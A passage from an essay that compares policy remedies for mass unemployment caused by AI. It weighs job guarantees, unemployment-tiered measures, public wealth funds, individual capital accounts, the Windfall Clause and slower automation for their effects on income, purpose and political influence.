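Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who can't find other work. Austria tried this from 2020 to 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the town that includes Marienthal, by offering a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022) that participants had more money, more structure in their days and a stronger sense that others valued them, but their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. The trial was small, but its results fit those from the Rohingya camps, where people benefited from work that no ordinary employer would have paid for.

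A job guarantee is therefore probably the best remedy for lost purpose, but paying 160 million Americans $30,000 a year would cost $4.8 trillion before any spending on supervisors or equipment. That is somewhat more than a basic income of $12,000 a year for everyone would cost.

It would also do little for workers' bargaining power if machines could do the same jobs, because the government could let the workers strike. The exception is work that people want a person to do. Anthropic suggests spending some of the gains from AI on teaching, health care and other services that are already short of staff. A teachers' strike would still put pressure on the government as long as parents insisted on human teachers.

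### Matching the response to unemployment

Anthropic's June 2026 framework for the United States sorts the remedies by how bad unemployment gets:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, basic relief once those run out, help for the hardest-hit industries, limits on how fast firms replace people |
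| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, possibly basic income and public wealth funds, more public jobs in care and teaching |

For scale, the rate reached 10 percent in 2009, and Gizmodo gives the twentieth-century peak as 25 percent, in 1933.

The sorting is useful because a measure that helps in one situation can do harm in another. Tax credits for keeping staff help during a temporary shock by delaying job losses. If the demand for labour has fallen permanently, they tie people's income to disappearing jobs, so Anthropic expects to phase some of these measures out. Unemployment benefits now depend on a person's old wage, but paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier is hard to justify after several years, so Anthropic would gradually move everyone to the same amount.

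The unemployment rate is a weak trigger, though, because it can stay low even as workers become redundant. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, participation and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. Some support has to start before any trigger, because an investment account that a government opens in the year its owner loses her job will contain almost nothing.

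The amounts could be far too small as well. The economic researchers Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggested starting a programme for workers displaced by AI at about $700 million a year. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent, about 10 million more Americans would be out of work, and the programme's starting budget would provide $70 a year for each of them. Mittal and Manning's proposal includes a way to expand the programme, which would clearly be necessary.

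### Owning a share of AI

Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed payments would be enough. Weeks reports that he now favours collective ownership of compute, company shares or something else. His company, OpenAI, made a similar proposal in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". One of these ideas is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would cover every citizen, including people with no investments of their own.

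Payments from ownership can grow with AI profits, whereas a fixed payment of $1,000 stays at $1,000 until politicians raise it. AI shares would also work as insurance, since they would probably be worth most in a future where AI had replaced most workers. Futurism objects that such a fund would tie people's income to the technology industry's booms and busts. Competition could also keep AI companies' profits low even as AI took people's jobs. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy, as Norway's does, would avoid most of this risk.

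A bigger problem is how small the proposed stake is. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values the 5 percent of OpenAI that Altman has discussed giving the US government at about $42.6 billion. That is $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 4 percent a year would give each person $5 annually. At that rate, paying everyone $12,000 a year would require a fund of more than $100 trillion.

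Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a much larger stake, requiring the companies it covers to hand over half their shares, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Even then, those companies would have to be worth about $205 trillion, more than six times US annual output, to pay everyone $12,000. A fund can therefore supplement incomes early on but could replace wages only after enormous growth.

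Individual capital accounts hold investments in each person's own name. The US government is putting $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At a return of 5 percent a year above inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18, but an income of $12,000 a year at the same return would require $240,000. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to all working-age adults and allow the accounts to hold stakes in AI companies. They can currently hold only index funds, which buy shares in many listed companies at once. Index funds could buy shares in Anthropic and OpenAI once those companies were listed.

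Altman suggested a third form of ownership before OpenAI's paper. In Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he describes "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a slice of the computing capacity behind a future model and could use it, sell it or give it to cancer research. If most people sold their slices, the scheme would give them a cash income that rose and fell with the price of compute. People who kept theirs could run AI on their own behalf, which cash from the state doesn't guarantee. But the chips would stay in a company's data centre, and owners would depend on that company to keep them running.

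Both companies have a commercial interest in how the public sees these proposals. Fortune (2026) reported in June that both were moving towards selling shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats OpenAI's paper as self-promotion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

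A public stake in AI companies would also give the government a reason to regulate them less strictly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. If the government held a 5 percent stake, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 20 percent would cost the government about $8.5 billion. This is a good reason to keep the regulator separate from the fund, and to have a fund that doesn't depend on one industry.

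Amodei's company has committed $350 million to policy research and fellowships, and says it is willing to pay its share of any new taxes. Those statements are welcome, but they don't bind the company to anything in the future where a commitment would matter most.

### A pledge to give away extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance, by contract, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Signing would cost a company little now, because none expects to earn that much soon, and would earn it some goodwill.

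In one illustration, a company gives away 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. World output is about $115 trillion. A company with profits of 2 percent of that, or $2.3 trillion, would give away about $240 billion, or $29 per person worldwide. The clause could pay for vaccines or relieve extreme poverty, but it would not replace wages unless profits were much larger.

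Enforcement is the main difficulty. A company that rich could move its profits elsewhere, spend years in court or persuade a government to release it from the contract. Companies may also drop such commitments early, as OpenAI did. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its controlling non-profit. In 2025, long before the cap had cost investors any money, OpenAI dropped it and gave the non-profit about a quarter of its shares instead.

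### Slowing or redirecting automation

A government could also try to keep people's labour valuable. Korinek and Suh calculate how fast automation should go if the only aim is to make wages grow as quickly as possible. In their 20-year AGI scenario, the government does nothing for about 14 years, because automation is good for workers until then. After that, it slows automation so that the share of tasks only people do shrinks by about 9 percent a year, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing.

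Slowing automation costs little at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of what it could have produced. Suppose full automation would make output 1,000, while the slower path makes it 20, with 15 going to workers. A 5 percent tax on the fully automated economy would give workers 50. If a government can be relied on to tax that output and share the revenue, slowing down is a poor way to raise incomes. Its main advantage is that workers don't have to rely on the government.

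Acemoglu argues for changing the kind of technology that firms build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson say that inventors can build tools that make workers more capable or machines that replace them, and that governments influence the choice. Governments do this partly through taxes. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American firms paid more than 25 percent tax on labour but about 5 percent on software and equipment, and that taxing the two more sensibly would raise employment by about 4 percent.

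There is evidence that AI can help workers in this way. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff solved about 15 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and beginners gained the most. But this works only while the person adds something to what the AI can do alone. If the assistant could handle the whole call for less than a worker's wage, her employer would have little reason to keep her. Acemoglu's policies look sensible for the transition and would probably delay redundancy, but they can't prevent it if AI becomes able to do everything more cheaply than people.

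Competition makes both approaches harder. Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement once unemployment reached about 10 percent, but only if they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers. Countries face the same pressure. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 2 percent a year while the other grows 18 percent, the second is more than four times as large after a decade. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the most powerful countries could then be those whose people had lost the most influence. Limits would need an international agreement, and each year countries would have more to gain by breaking it.

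### Could those in power stop the support?

In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) argues that basic income leaves people exposed, because a government that decided it couldn't afford to keep everyone alive could "just cut off the spigot". She argues that people are safer when others depend on them, and that paying them to stay outside the economy makes them "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants".

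Bryson would rather raise minimum wages and improve working conditions. That is a reasonable policy while labour is worth more than the minimum wage. But if an hour of someone's work is worth $3, a minimum wage of $15 leaves that person without a job. Her remedy therefore doesn't apply under full automation, although her diagnosis still does. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that state payments, besides leaving people without leverage over the government, would give it leverage over them, since it could threaten to withhold the money.

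How easily a government could stop paying depends on the legal form of the support. A payment in an annual budget is the easiest to stop, because politicians can end it by doing nothing. In 2021 the US government paid most families up to $300 a month per child. Congress let the payments lapse that December, and by the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022.

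A constitutional right is stronger if it covers the payment itself. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to create the state's oil fund and protect its capital. But in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the amendment did not protect the fund's yearly dividend, so governors and legislators have been able to cut it. A better amendment would set a formula for the payment and let any citizen sue for it. A government with a large enough majority could still change the constitution, but it would have to do so openly.

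Individually owned assets seem safer because the government would have to take something that already belongs to millions of people, but elected governments have done this. Argentina nationalised private pension accounts in 2008. In 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people to hand their private pension savings to the state or lose future state pension rights. Nearly all of them handed over their savings, and voters re-elected the government in 2014.

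People can also lose assets by selling them. In 1992, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs for a little cash, which helped a small group buy up much of the economy. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it could leave someone in an emergency with shares and no money for rent.

Assets with voting rights could protect influence as well as income, because shareholders can replace a company's directors. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes overlook such civic benefits. How much influence citizens would have depends largely on who casts the votes. Under Sanders's bill, the federal government would get voting rights and seats on company boards, and a seven-member commission would oversee the fund. Citizens would have influence over AI companies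 only through the same government that might want to stop paying them. They would have more influence if they elected the commissioners directly.

The stake could also shrink. If a company issued 10 percent more shares each year and the fund bought none, its 50 percent stake would fall to 19 percent in a decade. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites England's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as new industries grew.

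These legal differences matter most under a government that wants to save money but still obeys the courts. A ruler who could ignore the courts could take shares and pensions as easily as cancel a payment.

### Protecting influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures to protect people's influence directly. They would first track how much influence people are losing, for example by measuring AI's share of national income, how many major company decisions AI makes and how hard new laws are for people to understand. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's ownership of assets. In addition, they would develop faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

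Drago and Laine recommend three steps in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments should prevent AI catastrophes with better defences, such as protection against engineered pandemics, so that they have less excuse to put all powerful AI under central control. Developers should spread AI widely and build it to work for individual users. Citizens should strengthen democratic institutions before they lose their economic leverage. The second step is the least certain to work, since a person with her own AI would still have little bargaining power against a company with a million times as much compute.

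The limit on automation that does the least economic harm might be one that covers only the jobs that keep rulers in check. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and about 700,000 police officers, who together make up little more than 1 percent of its workforce. Keeping people in those jobs would reduce output far less than slowing automation everywhere, and it would preserve their ability to refuse unlawful orders. The limit would be hardest to maintain in the military, because a country whose rivals had automated their armies might lose a war.

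### How the remedies compare

The scores below are judgements about a future in which most people's work would not earn a living wage. Several remedies would score better today. The last column rates how hard each remedy would be for those in power, or for competition, to end.

| Remedy | Income | Purpose | Influence | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | High, if the payment is large enough | Low: cash alone did little for people without work | Low: recipients depend on whoever pays | Low in a budget, medium in a constitution |
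| Wage insurance | Low: there is no decent wage to top up | Low: few jobs to return to | Low: employers don't need the workers | Low: a budget can end it |
| Retraining | Low: no occupation pays enough | Medium: courses give people a goal for a time | Low: new skills are no scarcer than old ones | Medium: people keep the skill, but it may lose its value |
| Incentives to keep staff | Medium: wages last as long as the subsidy | Medium: people keep jobs machines could do | Low: the subsidy holds the job, not the worker's usefulness | Low: jobs end with the tax credit |
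| Job guarantee | High: it pays a wage | High: the trial in Marienthal supports this | Low, except where people insist on human service | Low: a budget can end it |
| Individual capital accounts | Medium: they need decades or large deposits | Low: they provide no activity | Medium: owners can fund campaigns | Medium: seizure is visible, but governments have done it |
| Public wealth fund | Medium: it needs very large stakes | Low: it provides no activity | Medium if citizens control its votes, otherwise low | Medium: law can protect the capital and the payment |
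| Shares of compute | Medium: it depends on the price of compute | Medium: people can use it for their own projects | Low: a company controls the chips | Low: the company can change the terms |
| Windfall Clause | Low: it pays nothing until profits are extreme | Low: it provides no activity | Low: recipients have no say over the company | Low: enforcement is hard against a very rich company |
| Slower automation | Medium: it protects wages but gives up output | High: people do work that others need | High: workers can still strike | Low: rivals gain by going faster |
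| Technology that assists workers | Low once AI needs no assistance from people | Medium: some people may still prefer to work with it | Low once employers can do without them | Low: firms can switch to replacing people |
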